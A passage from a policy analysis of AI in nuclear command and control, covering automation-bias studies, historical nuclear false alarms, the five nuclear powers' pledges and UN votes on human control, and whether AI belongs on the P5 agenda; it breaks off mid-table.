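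People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for participants with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners learn enough to trust the technology before they learn enough to question it. However, switching can correct a wrong answer when the advice is good. Participants got only about 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

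*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where participants could check the answer for themselves and the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of following it, against 18 per cent for the civilians. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for that. Military training is a plausible explanation, but the experiment cannot establish it, partly because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before AI tools became so familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military.

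The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The result therefore shows only that future officers respond to claims about testing, and a manufacturer's exaggerated claim might persuade them just as well.

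Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them.

Air defence accidents have involved both too much trust in automation and too little. According to Horowitz and Kahn, American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003, after their automated identification failed and crews followed a practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under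 extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training officers simply to distrust machines would not have made the *Vincennes* accident less likely.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, ran an exercise for the US State Department that was closer to the nuclear setting. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes how American officials and AI researchers played national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. Over successive rounds, the organisers introduced AI into early warning, merged its data streams, used the merged data for decision support, attacked that support and finally added targeting. The players trusted human sources more than machine ones. They worried that data might be corrupted and that rivals might skip testing, yet many wanted to leave the systems running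 during the crisis to see how well they performed.

The players' distrust was not always well founded. Policymakers disliked systems they found hard to understand, whether or not the systems were technically realistic, and some participants warned that officials overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. The players readily accepted a tool for reducing casualties but argued over one that estimated the risk of escalation. Wehsener and colleagues left measuring the trust gap to later research. They also thought the discussion would have gone very differently without AI researchers in the room, and few leaders are likely to have such researchers with them during an alarm.

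### Four false alarms

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed some 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The missiles were part of a drill, as UPI (2019) recounts. Simulated attack data had entered the live warning computer, which automatically passed the alarm to other command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* tells the famous story that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to wake President Carter, but documents released in 2020 have cast doubt on it, so an official citing the case should leave it out.

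A program that compared the screens with the raw sensor data would have caught the error at once, without machine learning. A machine-learning program that saw only the screens might have made things worse, because it would have been trained largely on simulations and could have confidently mistaken this one for a real attack.

On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show changing numbers of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. It happened again three days later. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, records that some crews again started their engines, while the president's airborne command post stayed on the ground. Software that looks for odd readings would probably have helped, because the numbers made no sense as an attack, but a routine check for transmission errors might have worked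 just as well.

The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that the automated parts of the system would probably mislead people again from time to time. But in a memo quoted by Time, he wrote that there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. This assurance depends on people seeing that the information is ambiguous. Software that turned the same confused data into a clear written summary could remove the sign that something was wrong.

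The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came during a much tenser period. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret American review from 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year. A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the launch of five American missiles, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, and ground radars then found no missiles. He later explained his decision by saying that a real American attack would hardly have begun with five missiles and that the satellite system was new.

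Better software might have recognised the reflections, but only if it had been trained on examples, and a new satellite system would have supplied few. Petrov's main argument came from knowledge of strategy, which the satellite computer lacked. A modern language model could have made the same argument, or it could have argued that five missiles were the start of a larger attack. The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found suggests that its answer might have varied from run to run. The greatest risk would have been using software to send the warning up the chain of command before Petrov had time to question it.

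On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews spotted a rocket rising from northern Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed it was not heading for Russia. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

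The sensors worked in this case, but the notice of the launch was mishandled. Software could have matched the rocket to the notice if someone had entered it, and might have calculated the rocket's path slightly sooner. But it could also have added to the alarm. Russian planners feared that an attack would open with a single high-altitude explosion to blind their radars, and a model trained on that scenario might have classified the lone rocket as a match.

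### Why the findings differ

In Payne's games a nuclear move usually led to further escalation, while in all four false alarms people waited. This does not show that people are calmer than language models, because the models faced a hostile opponent and had to act every turn, whereas the officers knew that attacks were extremely unlikely and could look for more evidence. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions did not let a model request more information, and Payne's list of actions did not include that option either. Checking another source ended the 1979 alarm, so the simulations leave out one of the most useful things a cautious adviser can do.

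Four good outcomes also do not prove that human judgement is reliable. If each alarm had carried a one in four chance of disaster, all four would still have ended safely about 32 per cent of the time (0.75^4). The real risk was probably lower, since an alarm had to pass several people and other sensors before anyone could fire. But the sample may be biased towards safe outcomes, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left no historians to record it. The cases are better evidence of how warning systems fail than of how often people will catch the failure.

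Studies also disagree about how much people trust machines. Survey participants often deferred to a machine, while the players in the State Department exercise doubted it. The survey participants had a few seconds to solve a visual puzzle, whereas the players were experts with time to discuss unfamiliar systems. A duty officer watching a radar screen is more like the survey participants, and a committee deciding whether to buy the software is more like the players. A government could therefore be too suspicious of a system when buying it and too trusting when using it in a crisis.

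Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI, although the 2023 survey suggests that it may first rise among people who know only a little about AI. Horowitz also thinks that a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate after an attack matters more for stability.

The most useful experiment would give serving officers a language model during simulated missile warnings, with some of the warnings false and some of the model's advice wrong. Jensen and colleagues call for research on people and models working together, and for experts to answer the same questions as the models. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but all their military participants were American cadets. Officials preparing for talks among the five would have no comparable evidence about the Russian,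 Chinese, British or French officers who would receive a machine's warning.

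## What the five governments have said and how they have voted on AI in nuclear command

China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have each said publicly that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such promise about AI. When the UN General Assembly demanded human control of nuclear command systems in a December 2025 resolution, China abstained and the other four voted against it. The votes differ from the promises partly because each text puts something different under human control, and partly because the governments are reluctant to let the General Assembly set nuclear rules for them.

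### The Western pledge of 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first joint pledge in a paper on responsible nuclear practices for the 2022 NPT review conference. They said they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and described this as long-standing policy. "Informing" a decision covers the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand, and "executing" it covers sending the order and launching the weapons. The sentence does not mention AI, and the three governments did not define "critical". A government could therefore let a program merge satellite and radar data unsupervised and argue that this step was not critical.

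Two of the three have also made national commitments. Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 promised to maintain "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. This rules out a machine making the decision but still allows extensive use of AI in the systems that support the person who does. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. A later president can replace the review but not the act, although the act's statement on AI sets no enforceable standard.

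Washington had mixed success in spreading the Western wording. It included the sentence in a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the version that other governments began to endorse that November. In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean urged China and Russia to match the Western commitment. At a summit on military AI in Seoul that September, 60 of the 100 countries present, but not China, adopted a non-binding document promising to keep nuclear weapons under human control, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

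### What Biden and Xi affirmed

China accepted narrower wording two months later. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The phrase now appears in the preamble to the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which none of the five supported.

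The affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could honour it and still leave its new early-warning system entirely to software, as long as a leader made the final choice. China's refusal in Seoul could mean that it objects to any promise about warnings and advice, or that it objected to something the Seoul document said about the many other military uses of AI it covered.

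Biden and Xi also left open whether a leader may decide in advance to use nuclear weapons. A leader who switches on an automatic retaliation system before an attack has arguably made a human decision, even if nobody can reverse it once the sensors indicate incoming missiles. The Western wording deals with this case better because it also covers carrying out the decision, which an automatic launch would do without human involvement.

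### The understanding between Trump and Xi

Donald Trump and Xi appear to have agreed on something broader and vaguer when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

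The first part of this account covers any military decision, but the second covers only major actions. A ship's defences that automatically shoot down an incoming missile might break the first rule but not the second. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. The understanding would apply to a nuclear strike, which is a major military action, but not clearly to warning software, which takes no military action. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because an officer who passes on a machine's recommendation without reading it is still involved.

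All of this comes from the American account. Reuters quoted no Chinese official and no agreed text, and it remains unclear whether Beijing has confirmed the understanding or how Beijing would describe it. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. An official who needs to cite a Chinese commitment would do better to use the Lima affirmation, which both governments announced and which explicitly mentions nuclear weapons.

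### What Russia has and has not promised

Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the five leaders' statement of January 2022, Russia also said it intended to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use. A launch started by software alone would be contrary to both.

But neither is a promise about AI. The doctrine sets out who holds authority within Russia, and the president can change it by decree. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia argues that each state should choose its own form of human control, so it might resist a shared definition even if it accepted the principle.

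Russia's Perimeter system, which passes on launch orders, could make it awkward for Russia to pledge human control of launches. Accounts differ on whether duty officers have to act before the system sends the orders. If they do, Russia could make the pledge without changing anything. If they do not, it would have to alter Perimeter or make a pledge inconsistent with how the system works. This is only a possible motive for Russia's opposition to the UN resolution, and its diplomats gave other reasons.

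### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico brought the subject to the General Assembly in autumn 2025 with the draft that became resolution 80/23. In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern that AI could reduce human control, distort the conditions in which leaders make decisions and leave them less time to respond. It says that flaws such as malfunctions, intrusion, bias and hallucinations (false output presented as fact) could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use. It notes the existing pledges and urges other states to make similar ones. It attributes the Lima affirmation to China and the United States, the 2022 wording to France and Britain, and no pledge to Russia. It omits that the United States had also joined in the 2022 wording.

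Four numbered paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly demands that human control and oversight continue over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that such systems will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The policies should also put this into practice. The Assembly asks these states to inform relevant forums about their measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.
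3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

The resolution is not legally binding, even though it uses the verb "demands". Its second paragraph put the most pressure on Russia, which had no comparable policy to cite. It also put pressure on China, because a sentence agreed at a summit falls short of a published national policy that explains how human control works in practice.

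### How the wordings differ

The Assembly's demand is broader than any of the pledges. The table shows how the three texts that mention nuclear weapons would apply to four uses of software, based on their plain wording.

| Use of software | Biden–Xi affirmation | Western pledge of 2022 | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It orders a nuclear strike without a human decision | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
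| It discards a satellite warning as false before any officer sees it | Allowed | Probably ruled out | Allowed only under human control and oversight |
| It carries a leader's launch order to the crews without human involvement | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed only under human control and oversight |
| It predicts when an early-warning radar will need repair | Allowed | Allowed, unless the repair counts as critical | Allowed only under human control and oversight |

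The texts all agree on the first row but differ on the second, where a mistake could hide a real attack from a leader or let a false warning through. China made no commitment about either error in the Lima formula.

The last row helps explain why a government that sincerely supports human control might dislike the resolution. Taken literally, paragraph 1 applies to every part of nuclear command, with or without AI. It would cover the kind of automatic link that spread the false alarm of 1979 from the American warning computer to other command centres. But the five could have interpreted "oversight" as requiring only that trained staff supervise the equipment, which all of them would probably say already happens. The broad scope is a better reason to ask for clarification or abstain than to vote against.

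### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December. Nine states voted against it in the Assembly, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same states, except the Central African Republic, had opposed it in committee, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

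Four of the five governments opposed the draft, and at their request delegations voted on it as a whole and on two of its paragraphs separately. The totals are listed as votes for, votes against and abstentions, and come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

| Text put to the vote | First Committee | General Assembly |
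|---|---|---|
| Whole resolution | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
| Preamble passage on AI's technical flaws | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Paragraph 4, on the 2026 agenda | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |

There was no separate vote on paragraph 1, so none of the five had to vote for or against human control as such. Britain, France or the United States could have asked for one, supported the paragraph and then opposed the rest. That would have made their position much clearer, although a yes vote would also have endorsed wording broader than their own.

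### Russia's explanation

Russia explained its position on 30 October, the day before the committee voted. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the interpreted speech, the Russian delegate called it counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from the wider question of strategic stability. The delegate also called the draft premature because states have no shared definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, and said that without shared definitions any commitment would be "speculative" and open to varied interpretations. The delegate added that because the subject is extremely sensitive, states should discuss it in an integrated way and "primarily among States possessing nuclear weapons potential".

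The last remark matters for the P5 process but is easy to overstate. RSIS summarises it as a demand that the nuclear-weapon states discuss the matter first. The delegate said, through an interpreter, "primarily", which concerns who should take part, not the order of the talks. Nine states possess nuclear weapons, so the delegate may not have meant only the five. It would be safer to check the original Russian before quoting the remark to a Russian diplomat.

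Even so, a meeting of the five would largely satisfy Russia's condition, and Russia would find it awkward to argue there that the subject belonged in another forum. It would probably insist on its usual broad agenda, since it rejects discussing the nuclear uses of AI in isolation. It could also repeat its objection about definitions.

That objection has some force, because American specialists disagree about whether the software already in early-warning systems counts as AI. But in paragraph 3 the Assembly called for an effort to reach common understandings, which Russia had said was missing, and Russia voted against that as well. Russia has also accepted undefined terms before, when it signed the five leaders' 2022 statement, which did not define "unintended use".

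### The Western and Chinese explanations

Britain, France and the United States explained their votes in a joint statement, which the French delegate delivered on 31 October (France, *Explanation of vote*, 2025). They begin by reaffirming their disarmament obligations under the NPT. RSIS reports that they said they could not support the AI draft because it did not reflect the technology's potential benefits for nuclear command.

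They were right about the omission. The preamble mentions opportunities mainly for verifying disarmament and making it more transparent, and doesn't mention software that could catch a false alarm or find a security flaw in a warning network. Other governments made much the same criticism without opposing the text. Australia said the draft would have benefited from more balance, but voted in favour because it sent "an important demand signal" about human control.

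Switzerland and Japan gave their views on 3 November, as recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The Swiss delegate wanted more on how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war, and thought the draft neglected the particular problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. Switzerland abstained on the passage about technical flaws, which it said seemed to confuse general computer problems with those specific to AI, but voted for the resolution as a whole. Japan, an American ally, abstained because of the balance between risks and opportunities. A lack of balance could therefore justify abstaining, but it does not adequately explain why the three governments voted against a principle they had already endorsed.

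The United States may have had a further reason for its vote on the nuclear text. Its delegate said on 3 November that the obstacle to nuclear disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia for failing to engage in meaningful arms control. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the American vote to the Trump administration's hostility to global governance of AI. However, the American explanation that Klare quotes concerned a wider resolution on military AI, which France and Britain did not oppose. Hostility to AI regulation may therefore help explain the American vote on the nuclear text, but probably not the French and British votes.

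China's reasons are harder to establish. RSIS describes them as similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, but Russia's reasons differed from those of the Western powers, so it is unclear which ones China shared. China may have disliked the call in paragraph 2 to publish nuclear policies. On 30 October it criticised another draft as an attempt to turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard, and said each country should take such measures voluntarily and according to its own conditions. Abstaining would also have spared Beijing from voting against a text that quoted Xi's commitment.

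### Why a pledge is easier than a resolution

RSIS suggests that the four opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. This interpretation fits how the Western three usually vote. According to Reaching Critical Will's list, they requested votes on more than a dozen nuclear drafts in the same session, which stopped those drafts from passing by consensus. A government can word and interpret its own pledge and judge whether it has kept it, but accepting a demand from the Assembly gives other states a standard to judge it by.

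Egypt's explanation supports this view. Its delegate said that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to win over the nuclear-weapon states, and that they "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland also credited Mexico with making the text more focused and balanced during the consultations. If the four had objected only to particular phrases, these concessions should have led at least one of them to abstain. But the concessions may have been too small, since the final text kept the word "demands" and the reference to whole command systems.

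The 2026 NPT review conference then dropped human control from its draft final document. Paragraph 4 gave the First Committee another opportunity that autumn, when any state could propose a new text under the agenda item but none had to. The 2025 votes therefore cannot be taken as the five governments' current positions without checking the committee's 2026 voting record. A follow-up text limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons would be a useful test of their motives. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have already accepted human control over that decision in their own statements, so a vote against the text would suggest that they object mainly to the Assembly's role.

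## Deciding whether AI goes on the agenda, and which kinds

Any of the five powers can propose or reject AI as a subject for the P5 process. France, which has chaired the process since the summer of 2026, has not listed AI among its priorities. Outside experts have urged the five to discuss it since at least December 2023, but they have been less clear about how much of military AI the talks should cover. The scope would largely determine which governments object.

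### The Normandy P5 Initiative

The most sustained proposal came from the Normandy P5 Initiative, which brought together experts from the five countries between 2022 and 2024. Its organisers were the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss institute that trains officials and hosts unofficial talks. Much of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI.

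Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) calls the initiative a track 2 dialogue, meaning that participants did not speak for their governments. The governments knew about it, because in the summer of 2022 the organisers consulted the Geneva disarmament ambassadors of China, France, Russia and Britain and the acting American representative. Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* (2022) names all five.

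The experts first recommended AI for the official agenda at a roundtable in Geneva on 11–13 December 2023. According to GCSP's *P5 Experts' Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), they wanted the five to discuss the link between AI and nuclear weapons, "initially at the working level". They proposed that the five explain how AI was likely to affect their doctrines, compare their definitions of the main AI terms and share experience of safety reviews. AI was one item on a long list that also included space security, missile defence and activity at nuclear test sites.

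The organisers did not say why the talks should start at working level, but the circumstances suggest some reasons. Mid-level officials were the ones still meeting. The experts counted five working-level meetings in the previous twelve months, and talks at that level would not require a Western minister to sit down with a Russian one. Officials also had to settle their own governments' policies before ministers could usefully explain them. *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a policy brief by the Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group that grew out of the initiative, lists among the obstacles a lack of clarity inside each of the five about how AI might enter nuclear command.

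The experts were gloomier when they met online on 24 June 2024. They noted that the five had failed to agree even on a general declaration that people would remain responsible for decisions about using nuclear weapons. GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) attributes official caution to confidentiality, competition, a belief that the technology was still immature and even denial that it posed any risk. The experts still considered the P5 process the "obvious place" for the subject, if the five sent the right people, but they thought an agreement to control AI in nuclear systems would need strong direction from national leaders. This is compatible with their earlier advice, since officials can compare terms and fears without a mandate to agree on anything, though they are unlikely to get much further on their own.

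The last roundtable took place in Geneva in December 2024, and the organisers published their summary the following February. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) lists political leaders, military officials and AI specialists among the participants. According to GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), they wanted a recently created experts' track of the P5 process to take up AI in nuclear command. They also suggested adding AI to the five powers' glossary, because discussing terms would be a good way to begin.

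In one conclusion they went much further, saying that neural networks, the technology behind image recognition and language models, are too unpredictable for war, so armed forces should not use them. Following this advice would be difficult because machine learning probably already contributes to many nuclear command systems.

The organisers wrote all three summaries and warned that none was a consensus document. An official therefore cannot cite them as proof that the Russian or Chinese participants supported a particular recommendation.

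The five do not appear to have acted on the advice. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group wrote that the official process did not cover the links between AI and nuclear weapons. Britain's description of the two meetings it chaired in 2025, reprinted in *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026), does not mention AI, though the subject may have come up in the exchanges on risk.

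In April 2026 Sahil Shah of the European Leadership Network proposed that Britain use the rest of its time as chair to change this. He wanted the five to include technologists in their delegations and begin structured work on AI, perhaps in a dedicated working group. The work would start with how AI affects crises and move towards common minimum standards.

### The case for putting AI on the agenda

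Four of the five governments have promised some form of human control but have not explained to one another what they mean by it. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient. Kimball writes that the nuclear-weapon states have not held sustained discussions about how each would apply it and have no agreed definitions or means of holding one another to account. If each government decides for itself what its promise means, the promise does little to reassure the others.

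Ignorance about other countries' systems may itself be a danger. The experts at the June 2024 meeting thought it was already adding to tension between the five. Each government can see that its rivals are buying AI but not what they will let it do, and military planners usually prepare for the worst. A briefing would give intelligence analysts a specific claim to check, though it would not remove the suspicion.

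The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group make another argument, based on speed. If one side analyses information faster than the other, its leaders gain time to think. If both sides speed up, neither gains an advantage, and both may have to leave more of the work to software. Neither government wants this, but neither can prevent it alone, so they have a reason to talk. The argument fits a fast conventional war better than a missile alarm, because faster software does not shorten a missile's flight time.

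Perry World House argues in a November 2026 paper that governments may find more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. Traditional arms control has stalled, while concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation and already led to modest progress on nuclear risk. Perry World House also wants any proposal to consider what China, a leader in AI, might accept. China refuses to discuss cuts to its arsenal, but in 2024 Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

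The evidence for this is still thin. Progress so far has mainly been statements, and the Perry World House paper introduces a project to look for workable measures, so it cannot yet list many. The Shenzhen summit that November provides evidence for both sides. Donald Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding on military AI, but their declaration with Vladimir Putin omits the subject.

The five might not need a new agenda item to discuss AI, which is a practical advantage because a formal item requires all five to agree. The December 2023 roundtable suggested widening their existing work on doctrine and risk reduction to cover each country's view of the threat from AI. A delegation that is already describing what it sees as a strategic risk can include another country's warning software, and the others would struggle to rule that out of order.

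### Objections and replies

Many states without nuclear weapons would suspect the five of discussing AI to avoid discussing their nuclear arsenals. The suspicion has some basis. One of the South China Morning Post's sources described AI in nuclear command as a safe subject for the Shenzhen talks, and the five meet so rarely that a new topic would take time from others. But they have not been using that time to disarm. The draft final document of the 2026 NPT review conference lost both its reference to human control and specific commitments to reduce arsenals, so leaving out AI did not help disarmament there. Shah would limit the damage by keeping the whole programme to four or five results. The objection would be much stronger if the five presented talks on AI as a way of meeting their disarmament obligations under Article VI.

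Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group, which support an agreement, concede that it may be "utopian" to expect any transparency about algorithms in such sensitive systems. Verification would be particularly hard because inspectors can't see software the way they can see missiles. A careless answer could also be damaging, especially for the smaller nuclear powers.

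However, governments can disclose procedures without disclosing code. A British official could say, for example, whether software can discard a warning before an officer sees it. The other delegations might not believe the answer, but they have the same problem with the nuclear doctrine briefings they already attend. Secrecy is therefore a good reason not to expect verified limits soon, but a weaker reason to keep military AI off the agenda.

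Some officials may fear that AI changes too fast for any understanding to last. Kimball reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research, which would speed up development further. Perry World House, however, argues that what matters is how quickly armed forces can absorb the technology. It says they do so slowly enough that an agreement made now would apply to capabilities that will keep changing for years, not months.

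This is convincing for American nuclear command, where outdated equipment slows the adoption of AI, but less so for conventional targeting. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. An understanding about such tools would need frequent revision.

A rule can also last longer if its wording doesn't depend on how software is designed. A requirement that an officer see each warning applies to any software. The December 2024 roundtable instead rejected neural networks but was willing to allow decision support from software that follows written rules, if leaders also had other sources. Many systems already combine the two, so the five could spend years arguing over how to classify a program.

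This is close to Russia's complaint that states have no shared definition of AI or human control. The proposed glossary entries would address that directly, but each edition of the glossary took about six years. It would be quicker to define the task instead of the technology. If a program merges satellite and radar data into one picture for duty officers, the five can ask who checks that picture and what happens when the two sources disagree. They can discuss this without first deciding whether the program counts as AI, though a ban would need a precise definition so that governments knew what they had given up.

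Another difficulty is that private companies develop much of the technology and know it better than diplomats do. According to Perry World House, commercial involvement can also help, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. But public tests of commercial models may reveal little about a system that a government has trained on secret missile data.

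The five states could get technical advice without giving companies seats in the P5 process. The December 2023 roundtable recommended unofficial meetings between nuclear specialists and large technology firms. One model is the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) set up with Microsoft in March 2024 and describes in *RAISE*. Governments would still decide what enters nuclear command, since a company that sells them software cannot connect it to an early-warning satellite without their permission.

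The last objection is that the P5 process lacks legitimacy, because most countries have no say in it although a nuclear war would affect them all. Experts at the June 2024 meeting accepted that all states had an interest and should take part in discussions on reducing the risks, if necessary in small or regional groups. The five still have a good case for making rules on nuclear command, since the rules would cover their own weapons, other governments have asked them to do this, and nobody else can carry out the rules. They would have a much weaker case for setting rules on conventional weapons, which many other states own or might be harmed by.

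The December 2023 roundtable and the 2025 policy brief both recommended that the UN Security Council endorse the five states' declaration. That endorsement could make this problem worse, because each of the five has a veto on the Council and other states would see them approving their own text. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but no permanent seats, would have particular reason to object.

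### Other forums for the subject

A government that wants to keep AI out of the P5 process can say that other bodies are already dealing with it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how AI appeared on the agendas of intergovernmental forums inside and outside the United Nations in 2025. Three of these forums could plausibly take up the subject.

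The broadest discussion is the one the UN General Assembly started with its resolution on AI in the military domain, which is separate from resolution 80/23 on nuclear command. The Assembly adopted the AI resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Russia and the United States voted against it, while China, France and Britain did not. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. In explaining the change, it warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted by Klare.

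The resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, open to all UN members and to non-governmental organisations. The United States stayed away. Russia attended and firmly opposed any binding measure. Most of the discussion was about conventional operations, but Klare reports that many participants insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear use. Participants agreed on little beyond the usefulness of further consultations.

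Talks on autonomous weapons are older and have a more specific purpose. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties include all five powers, India, Pakistan and Israel. The parties make decisions by consensus. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, most governments wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The parties settled for expert work in 2027 and 2028, and will decide later whether the result should be binding.

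France joined about 50 states in October in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real systems.

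*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of drafting. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed. At about 2 a.m. the draft still required the parties to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia rejected both expressions, and by 3:30 the parties had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

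The same instructions would be less of a problem in the P5 process, where the states consult but do not negotiate. The Geneva talks would also be a poor place to discuss nuclear warning. They cover only autonomous weapons, so they exclude a program that advises a president.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments meet with companies and researchers, do cover advice and have already dealt with nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States signed the 2024 Seoul document, which includes a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. Support among the largest military powers has since declined. At the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and the United States joined China in not signing. The organisers did not invite Russia to the first summit, in 2023, because of its war in Ukraine,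 and Russia has not endorsed any of the summits' texts.

| State | UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Autonomous-weapons talks, November 2026 | REAIM texts of 2023, 2024 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Did not oppose | Has backed a narrowly defined ban | Endorsed the first only |
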